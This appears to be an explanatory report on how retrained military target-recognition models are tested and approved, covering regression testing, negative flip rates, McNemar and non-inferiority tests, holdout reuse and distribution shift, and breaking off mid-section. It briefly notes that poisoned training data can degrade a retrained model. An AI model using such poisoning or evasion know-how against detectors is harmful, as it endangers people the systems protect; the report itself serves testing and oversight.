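# Validating retrained targeting models without human testers

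## What retraining changes and who signs for the new model

Armed forces use machine-learning models to find, classify and nominate targets in sensor data, and they retrain those models on new data when the scene in front of the sensors changes. The new version may behave differently from the old one on any input, including objects that do not appear in the new data. Each time, somebody has to establish that the new version does what its developers intended and has kept the old one's abilities. In the United States, that work passes through developers, testers, lawyers and officials, and finally to a commander, who decides whether to use the new version.

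### What the model does and why it goes out of date

A perception model takes in an image, such as a frame of drone video or a thermal picture, and outputs a list of detections. Each detection consists of a box around part of the image, a label ("tank", "truck") and a confidence score. Software discards detections below a threshold that users set. A targeting system may then combine the remaining detections with locations and other intelligence and propose some of them for attack.

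A targeting model learns how to recognise a tank instead of following rules that people wrote. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), developers show the model many examples and correct its wrong outputs until it has learned a procedure of its own. That procedure is stored in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, and an engineer generally cannot tell what any single one does.

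A targeting model depends on the examples it learned from, and an opponent can exploit this. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario discussed at a symposium on war and law in May 2025, in which the enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the targeting system stops recognising them. The remedy is to collect images of tyre-covered tanks, label them and retrain the model. A new sensor, unfamiliar terrain or a new decoy can also require new data and retraining. Deployed models are certain to meet conditions that their training data did not represent, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF) by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

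The pace of updates makes testing difficult. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first headed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that the Air Force used to upgrade its large software systems in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of testing. He expects AI models to be updated within hours or days, especially in a war.

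### Why a small update can have distant effects

When programmers fix a fault in ordinary software, they edit particular lines, and they can usually trace which other parts of the program depend on those lines. The fix may still break something that used to work, which engineers call a regression. Retraining has no equivalent of the edited line. For each of many labelled images, the training software compares the model's output with the label and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The weights that respond to a tyre-covered hull also help the model recognise trucks and bare tanks, so each shift can change how it responds to those too.

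Some change occurs even when the data stay the same. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, trained one type of image classifier twice on the same photographs, varying only the random numbers from which training starts. Both versions scored 78.3%, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the test images. Yan and colleagues call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. Over N test cases the negative flip rate is

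NFR = (number of cases with old model right and new model wrong) / N

and the reverse cases, which the new model corrects, are positive flips. The change in the overall error rate equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. An unchanged score can therefore hide any number of flips, provided that they cancel.

Developers can reduce the number of cases that flip from right to wrong after retraining, though so far with drawbacks. In a similar experiment with a smaller network, the error rate barely moved (30.24% for the old version, 30.29% for the new one), but 6.44% of the cases flipped from right to wrong. Yan and colleagues cut this share to 2.35% by penalising the new version during training for departing from the old one, especially where the old one had been right. Averaging many separately trained networks cut it to 1.70% but required running about fifteen times as many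 weights. These were classifiers of everyday photographs and are several years old, so the percentages do not carry over to a vehicle detector.

Work on detectors points the same way. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that adding new images to the old training data leads to a high negative flip rate in classifiers as well. Training on the new images alone is riskier. If annotators receive images of a new decoy launcher and label only the launchers, the training software counts any unlabelled trucks in the same frames as background, and the model learns to ignore trucks. *Better Matching, Less Forgetting* (2026) describes this as background shift. Forgetting can also occur when the list of objects stays fixed and only the imagery changes, as with tyres on tanks. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026), which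 studies models that spot drones in thermal images, identifies changes in the targets' apparent size between datasets as a primary driver. *STAR-IOD* (2026) presents a method to limit forgetting in overhead imagery but still records losses on most of the earlier object types.

### How testers look for a regression

Developers divide their labelled images so that testers have some that the model has not learned from. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, sets out the division. Developers use training data to fit the model, and nobody may use these data to evaluate its operational performance. Validation data come from the same population as the training data, and developers use them to check the model's progress and adjust the training settings. Test data, which developers and government testers share, show what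 the trained model can and cannot do. The manual adds an independent test dataset, which the testers keep from the developer.

Precision and recall summarise a detector's results. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds.

An invented test set shows 50 tanks, 30 bare and 20 covered in tyres. The old version finds 28 bare tanks and 4 covered ones, and marks 8 tractors as tanks. Its precision is 80% (32 of 40 detections are correct) and its recall is 64% (it finds 32 of 50 tanks). The retrained version finds 24 bare tanks and 18 covered ones and still marks 8 tractors, so its precision and recall are both 84%.

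The update is a success on either measure, but the new version misses five bare tanks that the old version found and finds only one that the old version missed. Recall on bare tanks has fallen from 93% to 80%. A regression test, a fixed set of checks run on every new version, would expose the loss. Testers would keep the 28 bare tanks that the old version found as test cases, run the new version on them and see five failures. The test does not determine whether losing five bare tanks is acceptable in exchange for finding fourteen covered ones.

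### One update on its way to the field

The full American chain applies to a model inside a weapon. Software that only sorts imagery for analysts would skip some of the steps. In practice, the steps overlap.

The developer, usually a company, first checks whether the new version beats the old one on the data it holds, using test scores and regression tests. Those data may not represent conditions in the war well. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, point out that the Pentagon may lack access to the company's training data and may hold sensitive mission data that it cannot share with the company.

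The programme manager, the official who runs the purchase and upkeep of the system, then decides whether to take the update forward and how much more testing it needs. Under the manual, the manager must have written down in advance the criteria that trigger new operational testing after fielding, and must give the testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The evidence at this point is therefore the developer's results, which are checked against a plan.

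Developmental testers, who work for the government, check whether the system meets its technical specification and the contract. They draw on laboratory work, simulation and trials of the model inside the actual equipment. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), separates tests of the model alone from tests of its integration with the surrounding system, of how well it helps the people who work with it, and of the whole system in representative missions. A good score on images covers only the model. If the specification predates the tyres, it gives testers nothing to check the ability that the update was meant to add against.

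An operational test agency, separate from the developer, tests whether ordinary users can accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. It relies on a trial with representative crews and on test data that the developer did not train on. For systems that perform mission-critical or safety-critical tasks, the National Academies committee agreed with the Pentagon's independent test office (the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E) that every substantive update needs an operational test before fielding. The committee suggested a "mini-OT", a short operational test that could run in a detailed simulation, and expected the amount of testing to depend on the scope of the change. That is sensible for ordinary software, but the scope of a change is hard to know in advance when a model is retrained. A developer can state how many images are new, but Yan and colleagues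 produced thousands of flips with no new images at all.

US policy requires a legal review of new and modified weapons. The reviewing attorney considers a weapon's design, intended use and expected effects to decide whether it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. Retraining seems most likely to reopen the question of whether the weapon is indiscriminate, since a version that mistakes more tractors for tanks is harder to direct at military objectives. *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, the International Committee of the Red Cross's guide to the treaty rule on weapons reviews, also calls for review of a weapon modified after passing, but the United States has not joined that treaty. In the Army, soldiers invalidate the earlier legal opinion if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.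 In the Lieber Institute piece, two officers urge the Army to settle when retraining on new enemy tactics amounts to such a change. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in weapon systems* also requires senior officials to approve some modified autonomous weapons again.

Another official grants the authority to operate, and so accepts the security risk of running the software on a military network. The evidence is security assessments, which cover known vulnerabilities, the protections in place and the plan for closing gaps. The decision does not depend on whether the model can find tanks, although tampering with the training data can affect both security and performance. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) warns that corrupted or poisoned data can make a retrained model significantly worse, which is one reason the committee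 says retraining in the field requires regression testing.

Finally, the commander decides whether to use the new version on a particular mission. The Department of Defense requires commanders and operators who authorise or use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The commander relies mostly on second-hand evidence from test reports, warnings about the conditions in which the system fails, and training, plus whatever the unit has seen for itself. In 2023 the National Academies committee found that Air Force operational units had neither the trained people nor the infrastructure to monitor, retrain or re-certify models. Shanahan has suggested having a person in each unit with a special qualification to test AI, since in wartime an update cannot always go back to a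 central test facility.

### Measurement, judgement and responsibility

A human tester supplies three things in this chain, and the case for having software take over differs for each.

Measurement means running the model on cases with known answers and counting the results. A test harness, the software that runs a model on tests and computes its scores, already does much of this. The National Academies committee reported that one developer on Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme to apply computer vision to drone video, built an evaluation system that cut the time needed to evaluate a vendor's model from months to hours, using test data the vendors could not see. The system checked only the accuracy of models in isolation. DoD Manual 5000.101 tells test organisations to automate as much as possible, including regression testing.

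People must judge what to measure and what result is good enough. Somebody had to decide that the invented test set should contain tyre-covered tanks, that tractors were the likely source of confusion, and how many lost detections of bare tanks to tolerate. If those choices are wrong, the results can be calculated correctly and still be irrelevant. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave Air & Space Forces Magazine an example that did not involve perception. A dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had beaten a human pilot in simulation. When DARPA put it into a real aircraft with a safety pilot aboard, the pilots kept switching it off, often because of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers. The pilots may have been too cautious, and Wallin was partly making a point about user acceptance, but they were applying a standard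 that the simulated contests had not captured.

A named person takes responsibility for a version of the model by approving it for use. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose framework the National Academies committee recommends, calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. In his account, testing provides the evidence, but someone with the authority to do so must still authorise the system. No court or superior can hold a test harness accountable if a version that passed every check then kills the wrong people. An official could, however, approve in advance any version that passes a given set of tests, without signing for each one. The Pentagon already has an arrangement of this kind for security risk, called continuous authorization. Extending it to a model's ability to tell a tank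 from a tractor would make approval depend mostly on the tests, where it now depends on a person's decision.

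## What a held-out test can prove: an updated vehicle detector, worked through

If test results are to replace an official's decision on each new version, they have to establish that the version is good enough. There are statistical limits to what a given number of images can establish, whoever runs the test. A small invented example shows most of them.

A developer has retrained a vehicle detector. Testers run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 images, a held-out test set that neither version was trained on. Each image shows one military vehicle, which a version either finds or misses. The old version finds 900 and the new one finds 920. All counts in this example are made up, including the later ones for trucks and ambulances. Because every image contains a military vehicle, the test measures only recall. To count false alarms, such as tractors marked as tanks, testers would need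 other images.

### Forty lost vehicles behind a gain of twenty

Sorting the images by what each version did with them gives more detail than the two scores:

| | New version finds the vehicle | New version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old version finds the vehicle | 860 | 40 |
| Old version misses it | 60 | 40 |

The new version detected 60 vehicles that the old one missed, and missed 40 that the old one detected. Those 40 are negative flips, and a report that gave only the scores would hide them. The negative flip rate is 40/1,000, or 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the cases that the old version got right, which here gives 40/900, or 4.4%, so a quoted rate needs to include its denominator.

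Yan and colleagues offered a way to judge whether 4% is a lot. The new version misses 8% of all vehicles, so if its misses were independent of the old version's, it would also miss 8% of the 900 vehicles the old one found, or 72. It missed 40, which is 56% of 72. Yan and colleagues call this share the relative negative flip rate.

Detections lost in an update matter more when an opponent can look for them. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) uses the term "security regression" for malware that a detector caught before an update but misses afterwards. The military equivalent would be an old camouflage pattern that works again after the update.

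The gain of 20 might also be luck. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks this for two fixed models on the same cases. It leaves out the 900 images on which the versions agree (860 that both find and 40 that both miss), since those images cannot show which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. A hundred tosses give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 is two standard deviations too many. In the usual notation, with b vehicles gained and c lost,

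χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 100 = 4.0

and the p-value is 0.046. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the versions were in truth equally good. Many testers subtract 1 from the difference, a continuity correction, because counts are whole numbers and the χ² curve is smooth:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 19² / 100 = 3.61

With the correction, the p-value is 0.057, just above the conventional limit of 0.05. An exact calculation based on coin tosses also gives 0.057, so the corrected figure is the better one. Whether the update counts as a significant improvement therefore depends on whether the correction is used, and somebody has to decide that before the test.

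Testing both versions on the same images makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the testers had used a different 1,000 images for each version and got the same scores, the p-value would have been about 0.12. Running both versions on the same images can also reduce labelling. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) ran two models on unlabelled data and labelled only the cases where they disagreed, which took a median of 327 labels, against 2,906 when labelling cases at random. The comparison needs no labels if the models disagree less often than the drop in accuracy that the operator would tolerate. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and it tested classifiers, for which agreement is easy to define. Two versions of a detector rarely draw the same box, so testers would first have to decide when two boxes count as agreeing.

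### Showing that an update is no worse

McNemar's test compares overall scores, and a version that scores better overall can still be worse at something important. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) compares a hospital risk model retrained on its existing inputs with one updated to also use laboratory results. Among admitted patients without laboratory results, a list of the riskiest 10% caught 8.0% with the retrained model and 0.8% with the updated one.

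Testers call such a subset of cases a slice. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 images show trucks parked under trees, and that in these the new version found 8 vehicles the old one missed but missed 12 the old one found. McNemar's test gives a χ² of 0.8 and a p-value of 0.37, so testers who block updates only on significant evidence of harm would let this one through. With fewer truck images, the update would be even more likely to pass, because small samples rarely produce significant results.

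A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. Somebody first chooses a margin, the largest drop that the users could accept. The new version passes only if the data rule out a drop larger than the margin. With n images, the estimated change is (b − c)/n, and a 95% lower bound on the true change is approximately

lower bound = (b − c)/n − 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves a 5% risk on one side. For all 1,000 images the bound is 2.0 − 1.6 = +0.4 points. The new version passes with any margin, including zero. For the trucks it is −2.0 − 3.7 = −5.7 points. With a margin of 3 points the new version fails, because it might be finding almost 6 trucks fewer in every hundred.

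*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares a rule that releases a new model unless harm is proven with a non-inferiority test. In one calculation, the new model is truly 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The proof-of-harm rule releases the model 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test passes it 0.08% of the time. In a simulation with 32 slices of 512 cases each, one slice had dropped 2.2 points against a margin of 2.0 and the others had improved. The proof-of-harm rule released that model in 99.7% of trials and the non-inferiority test in 2.6%. The 99.7% is less alarming than it looks because the harm barely exceeded the margin. But the proof-of-harm rule did get laxer as the number of slices grew, because testers who look for harm in many places demand stronger proof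 in each to avoid false alarms.

A non-inferiority test that a version must pass on every slice needs no adjustment for the number of slices. A version that is unacceptable on one slice is accepted only if it passes on that slice, and the chance of that is at most 5%, however many other slices there are.

The drawback is that good updates fail too. A new version that is exactly as good as the old one on trucks, but disagrees with it on 10% of the images, needs about 690 truck images to have a four-in-five chance of passing with a margin of 3 points. With ten independent slices of that size, it would pass all ten only about one time in nine. Zhang and colleagues saw this in their only test on real data, which used small networks that read handwritten digits. In the second round, the candidate networks scored between 95.4% and 95.7% on average, against 94.8% for the old ones. Every candidate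 still failed the test, which used a margin of 3 points, 35 to 37 images per digit and a more cautious formula than the one above.

### Errors too rare for the test set

Some errors are worse than a missed truck. Suppose that the testers also have 40 images of ambulances, and that the new version marks none of them as a target. If its true error rate is p, the chance of 40 correct results in a row is (1 − p)^40. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

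(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

The perfect result is compatible with an error rate of about 7%, or one ambulance in fourteen. A version that misclassifies one ambulance in a hundred would make no errors on the test two times out of three. Comparing the new version with the old one does not help if both are right on all 40 images, because McNemar's test uses only the images on which one version is right and the other is wrong.

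To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough images to make an unbroken run unlikely at that rate:

0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, n cases without an error give an upper bound of about 3/n. A single error among the ambulances would raise the requirement to about 4,740 images. Zhang and colleagues saw no harmful release in 4,000 trials and gave an upper limit of 0.092%, rather than the 0.075% from the formula above, because they used a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% on each side.

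All of these figures assume that the cases are independent, meaning that an error on one image does not make an error on another more likely. Frames from one video break the assumption badly. If the 40 images show one ambulance driving down one road, they amount to little more than a single case. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

where m is the number of images in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. Take 3,000 ambulance frames from 30 video clips, with 100 frames in each and a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 59 independent images, and the upper bound is then roughly 5%, not 0.1%. Testers would do better to count vehicles, places or flights than frames. The images must also be a fair sample of what the detector will meet, and no formula here corrects for distribution shift.

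### What happens when the test set is used again

These calculations are for one new version and one fresh test set. Suppose that the developer sends an update every week, that none of the updates is any better than the version in use, and that each has a 5% chance of passing as an improvement. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes within a year is

1 − 0.95^52 = 0.93

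On average, 2.6 of the 52 will pass. Zhang and colleagues describe a related problem, in which small drops tolerated in each release can add up to a large one. With a margin of 1 point and weekly releases, the detector could in principle lose a large part of its ability in a year without failing a test. Medical regulators call this bio-creep, and it appeared regularly in the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) when the approval policy did not control its error rate. Comparing each version with a fixed reference version, as well as with the previous one, would prevent this gradual decline.

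Testers rarely have a fresh test set every week, and reusing the old one adds another problem, because developers who learn the results keep the changes that scored well and drop the others. Over time, the model comes to suit the particular images in the test set, even if no developer has seen them. The same happens when a developer trains many candidates and sends the one that scores best. If 20 candidates are no better than the old version, and each estimated gain has a standard error of 1 point, the best will appear to have gained up to 1.9 points on average, nearly all of the gain in the invented example. The apparent gain will be smaller if the candidates make similar errors. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, testers checked 100 harmful candidates on one test set and released any that passed. They released at least one in 97.5% of trials, and in 3.0% after dividing the 5% risk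 among the candidates.

In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) measured how often apparent improvements are false on real datasets. When a simple rule accepted every update that scored better on the validation data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better on data set aside from the start. The share was 38% to 64% where the apparent gain was half a point or less, and at most 4% where it was above 2 points. To reduce these errors, Sunaryono splits the data into three parts, picks an update using two of them and tests it on the third, in rotation. An update is accepted only if a lower bound on its gain exceeds a margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to between 0% and 1.7%. The main results come from statistical classifiers much simpler than an image detector, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

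*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to use one held-out set many times, now known as the reusable holdout. Developers work freely with the training data but can reach the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout, which scores each new version of the model on both sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold (1 point, say, plus some random noise), the program returns the training score, so the developers learn only that the two agree. If the scores differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added. After it has done this a fixed number of times, it stops answering. The noise hides the influence of any single image, so developers cannot fit a model to the quirks of the held-out set.

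The guarantee is strong on paper. The number of questions that the program can answer grows exponentially with the number of held-out images, as long as the number of answers that reveal overfitting grows no faster than its square. It has limits that would bite in this setting:

- The images must be independent draws from one unchanging population. An enemy who puts tyres on tanks changes the population.
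- A neural network often scores far better on its own training images than on new ones. Almost every question would then use up budget, unless developers gave the program a second set of unseen images to compare with.
- The worst-case guarantee needs a great deal of data. With the noise setting in the 2015 theorem, 52 answers accurate to within 2 points at 95% confidence call for at least four million held-out images, even if the budget is a single unit.

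Other schemes reveal less. The Ladder mechanism, which *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes, publishes a new score only when it beats the best one so far by a large enough margin. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) proposes telling developers only whether a version passed, and spreading the permitted risk over every possible sequence of passes and failures. A year of weekly pass-or-fail answers can turn out in 2^52 ways, and a test strict enough to hold for all of them needs about 39,000 ambulance images without an error, which testers could reuse all year. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead uses a fresh sample for every candidate after developers have frozen it. With the 5% risk shared over the year, that would take about 6,900 ambulance images a week, or some 360,000 in all.

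Reusing a test set has done less damage in practice than theory allows. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* cites an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting to the test set. This is reassuring for overall scores on large sets, but it is weaker evidence for a slice of 40 ambulances, where one or two images can decide the result.

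### Wrong labels

The example so far assumes that the labels are right. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and people checked them. Correcting or removing the bad labels did not change how the models ranked on those benchmarks. These were public datasets, and images of camouflaged vehicles may well be harder to label.

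At that rate, 33 of the 1,000 vehicle images would have a wrong label, more than the 20 images that separate the two versions. The errors may not favour either version, but even a few could change a close result. If just one of the 60 gains is really a loss because its label is wrong, the counts become 59 and 41, and the uncorrected McNemar p-value rises from 0.046 to 0.072.

Label errors distort the test more when the detector's own errors are rare. Of 3,000 images labelled "ambulance", about 99 would show something else. If those 99 showed military trucks and the detector recognised them all correctly, it would fail the test. People would therefore have to check every apparent error before counting it. If they check only the new version's errors, every correction will be in its favour. It is fairer to review all 100 disagreements without knowing which version gave which answer. This review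 would still miss cases in which both versions make the same mistake as the label. Those cases affect the claim that fewer than 1 ambulance in 1,000 is at risk, though not the comparison between the versions.

### Training for fewer negative flips

Developers can also legitimately reduce the number of images a non-inferiority test needs by making the two versions disagree less often. That number is proportional to the disagreement rate, so halving the disagreements would cut the 690 truck images to about 345.

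The penalty that Yan and colleagues put on departures from the old version also worked when they started from a model already trained on other photographs, cutting the share of cases that flipped from 7.77% with ordinary training to 2.71%. It worked poorly when the new model had to learn additional classes, cutting the rate only from 8.05% to 7.07%. This second case is more relevant to a detector that must learn a new type of launcher.

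Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, aimed at that weakness. During training they add a fixed bonus to the model's scores for the new classes, then remove it when training ends. Without the bonus to lean on, the old classes have to learn a wider safety margin. Because this alone would leave the new classes under-trained, they also train the model to imitate two others, the old version and a separate model trained on all classes in the ordinary way. Their negative flip rates, with the better variant of each method, were:

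| Update | Ordinary training | Yan and colleagues' method | Ricci and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many classes (ImageNet photographs) | 9.15% | 7.55% | 6.02% |
| Twice as many classes and a larger network (ImageNet) | 6.14% | 5.15% | 3.49% |
| Pretrained network with a retrained final layer (CIFAR100 photographs) | 7.08% | 6.58% | 3.26% |

In the first row, the variant with the fewest flips raised the overall error rate from 32.9% to 34.1%. The other variant had almost as few flips (6.09%) without a similar increase in error. The method requires training an extra model, and developers must tune the size of the bonus for each dataset.

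Work from 2026 has not removed the problem. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes capping the negative flip rate at a chosen constant during training. This limits flips on the training data, so it does not replace the test. *Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026), a paper on detectors, reports better retention of earlier object types, but its method still fails on small, partly hidden and blended-in objects, and a camouflaged vehicle can be all three. Developers also cannot reliably predict which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* found no signal that did so across tasks for language models, so it offers little help to testers who hoped to have people check only the doubtful cases.

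### A pass rule for a machine

Software has checked new models against preset rules for years. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that lets users set conditions, such as a limit of 10% on changed predictions or an accuracy gain of at least 1 point, and returns a pass or a fail. On the raw counts, the invented update meets both conditions. It would fail the condition in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026), a gain of at least 2 points with 95% confidence, because the lower bound on its gain is 0.4 points. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for text classifiers, runs every version on the same stored test set. In a pilot, it flagged 16 regressions in 27 reports and classed 11 of them as serious enough to block release.

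A rule based on the calculations above could require developers to freeze the new version before the test. The machine would then release that version only if it met all four conditions, each with 95% confidence, and would otherwise keep the old one.

| Condition | Requirement | Invented update |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles found overall, new version minus old | Lower bound above −1 point | +0.4 points: pass |
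| Vehicles found in each slice, new version minus old | Lower bound above −3 points | −5.7 points for trucks under trees: fail |
| Negative flips, as a share of the vehicles that the old version found | Upper bound below 6% | Just under 6%: pass |
| Ambulances marked as targets | Upper bound below 1 in 1,000 | About 72 in 1,000: fail |

The machine keeps the old version. The developers may repair the new one, but the repaired model counts as a new attempt and needs either new test images or a share of a risk budget that testers set in advance.

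No step in this needs a person on the day. All the same, people had to make these choices beforehand:

- **What to count.** Someone decided that an image is the unit, how closely a box must fit before a vehicle counts as found, and how confident the detector must be.
- **Which images to use.** Someone collected them, settled their proportions and ruled on disputed labels.
- **Which slices to check.** Trucks under trees are in the table because a tester thought of them. The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues give does not extend to slices that nobody has defined.
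- **How much loss to accept.** The margins of 1 and 3 points, the 6% and the 1 in 1,000 are judgements about missed targets and dead patients. If a force's detectors look at 10,000 ambulances in a campaign, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means about ten marked as targets.
- **How sure to be.** Someone chose 95%, a one-sided bound and a particular formula. The McNemar result in the example depended on a choice of this kind.
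- **How to spend the test set.** Someone decided how many attempts share the 5% risk, what developers learn after each, which older version serves as the reference and when to retire the images.
- **What to do after a failure.** Keeping the old version is a sound default if the old version still works. If the enemy has just covered its tanks in tyres, the old version is the one that cannot see them, and a failed test leaves it in service.

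## Experiments on testing a model after conditions have changed

The calculations for the hypothetical vehicle detector hold only if the test images are a fair sample of the images it will process in use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. If 1,000 test images from March show bare tanks, a good score on them is weak evidence of how well the model detects tanks that crews covered in tyres in June. Another 10,000 images from March would make the estimate for bare tanks more precise, but it would still be weak evidence about the covered ones.

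Drones and radars record new images constantly, but labelling them is slow because somebody has to establish what was really there. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* that operators can rarely verify an uncooperative target in real time. Labelling radar echoes takes manual checks, corroboration from other sources or later analysis. Labelled examples are scarcest just after the opponent changes something, such as its camouflage, when the old model is already failing. There may be plenty months later, but until then the force will have fought with the old model or with an update that nobody had tested on the new camouflage.

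### The Air Force's 2021 test

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target-recognition program that failed when conditions changed. The program first received data from a sensor that searched at an oblique angle for a single surface-to-surface missile, then from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data. The military news site Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

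The test can be confidently dated to 2021. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* had quoted Defense One by 13 December of that year, and Military Times also places the test in 2021. Military Times took both percentages from Defense One, so it does not independently confirm them. It also says that the program scored 25% in real conditions, whereas Defense One describes only a test.

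Simpson gave round numbers, and Defense One does not report the number of images or define accuracy. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the drop cannot be attributed to the angle alone. Even so, the program could have passed any regression test that used only oblique images. Users who relied on its confidence scores to decide which detections to check would have checked too few.

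### Accuracy on freshly collected images

A model's accuracy can fall even when nobody intends to change the kind of images it is tested on. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two public collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original selection and labelling steps as closely as they could, collecting 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Existing models were 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 set than on the old one, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet set. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance does not explain this drop, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point.

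The better models lost less accuracy on the new images, and the ranking of the models barely changed. This is evidence against the explanation that years of reuse had fitted the models to the old test images, because the newest models, which developers had tuned against those images for longest, should then have lost the most. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, so a model that scored 95% on the old images would score about 88% on the new ones, and a model that scored 90% would score about 79%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of the candidate images. The old test sets therefore ranked the models well but overstated their accuracy on new images.

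Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many more kinds of shift. They plotted each model's accuracy before the shift against its accuracy afterwards, and in many cases the points fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. One test used satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing. The line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models. A later fit to the same satellite data gives a = 0.952 and b = −0.163, so a model with 60% accuracy on the older images would have about 53% on the newer ones.

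The linear relationship between scores before and after a shift breaks down in some cases. Models that had scored 95% before the shift scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images of tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Adding random grain to photographs also greatly weakened the relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse it, so that models with higher scores before the shift do worse afterwards.

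Miller and colleagues found that training on extra data from elsewhere sometimes moved models off the line that related other models' accuracy under the old conditions to their accuracy under the new ones. A developer who adds pictures of tyre-covered tanks is trying to move the model off that line, so a line fitted to earlier versions may not predict how well the retrained model will work.

### Larger drops in radar and satellite images

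In recent work on overhead imagery, accuracy also drops after a shift, sometimes much more than it does on photographs. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, which can be taken in any weather, by day or night. Shaya varied the depression angle, or how steeply the radar looks down, and kept the amount of training data fixed.

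| Gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (networks trained at a single angle) | 83–89% |
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

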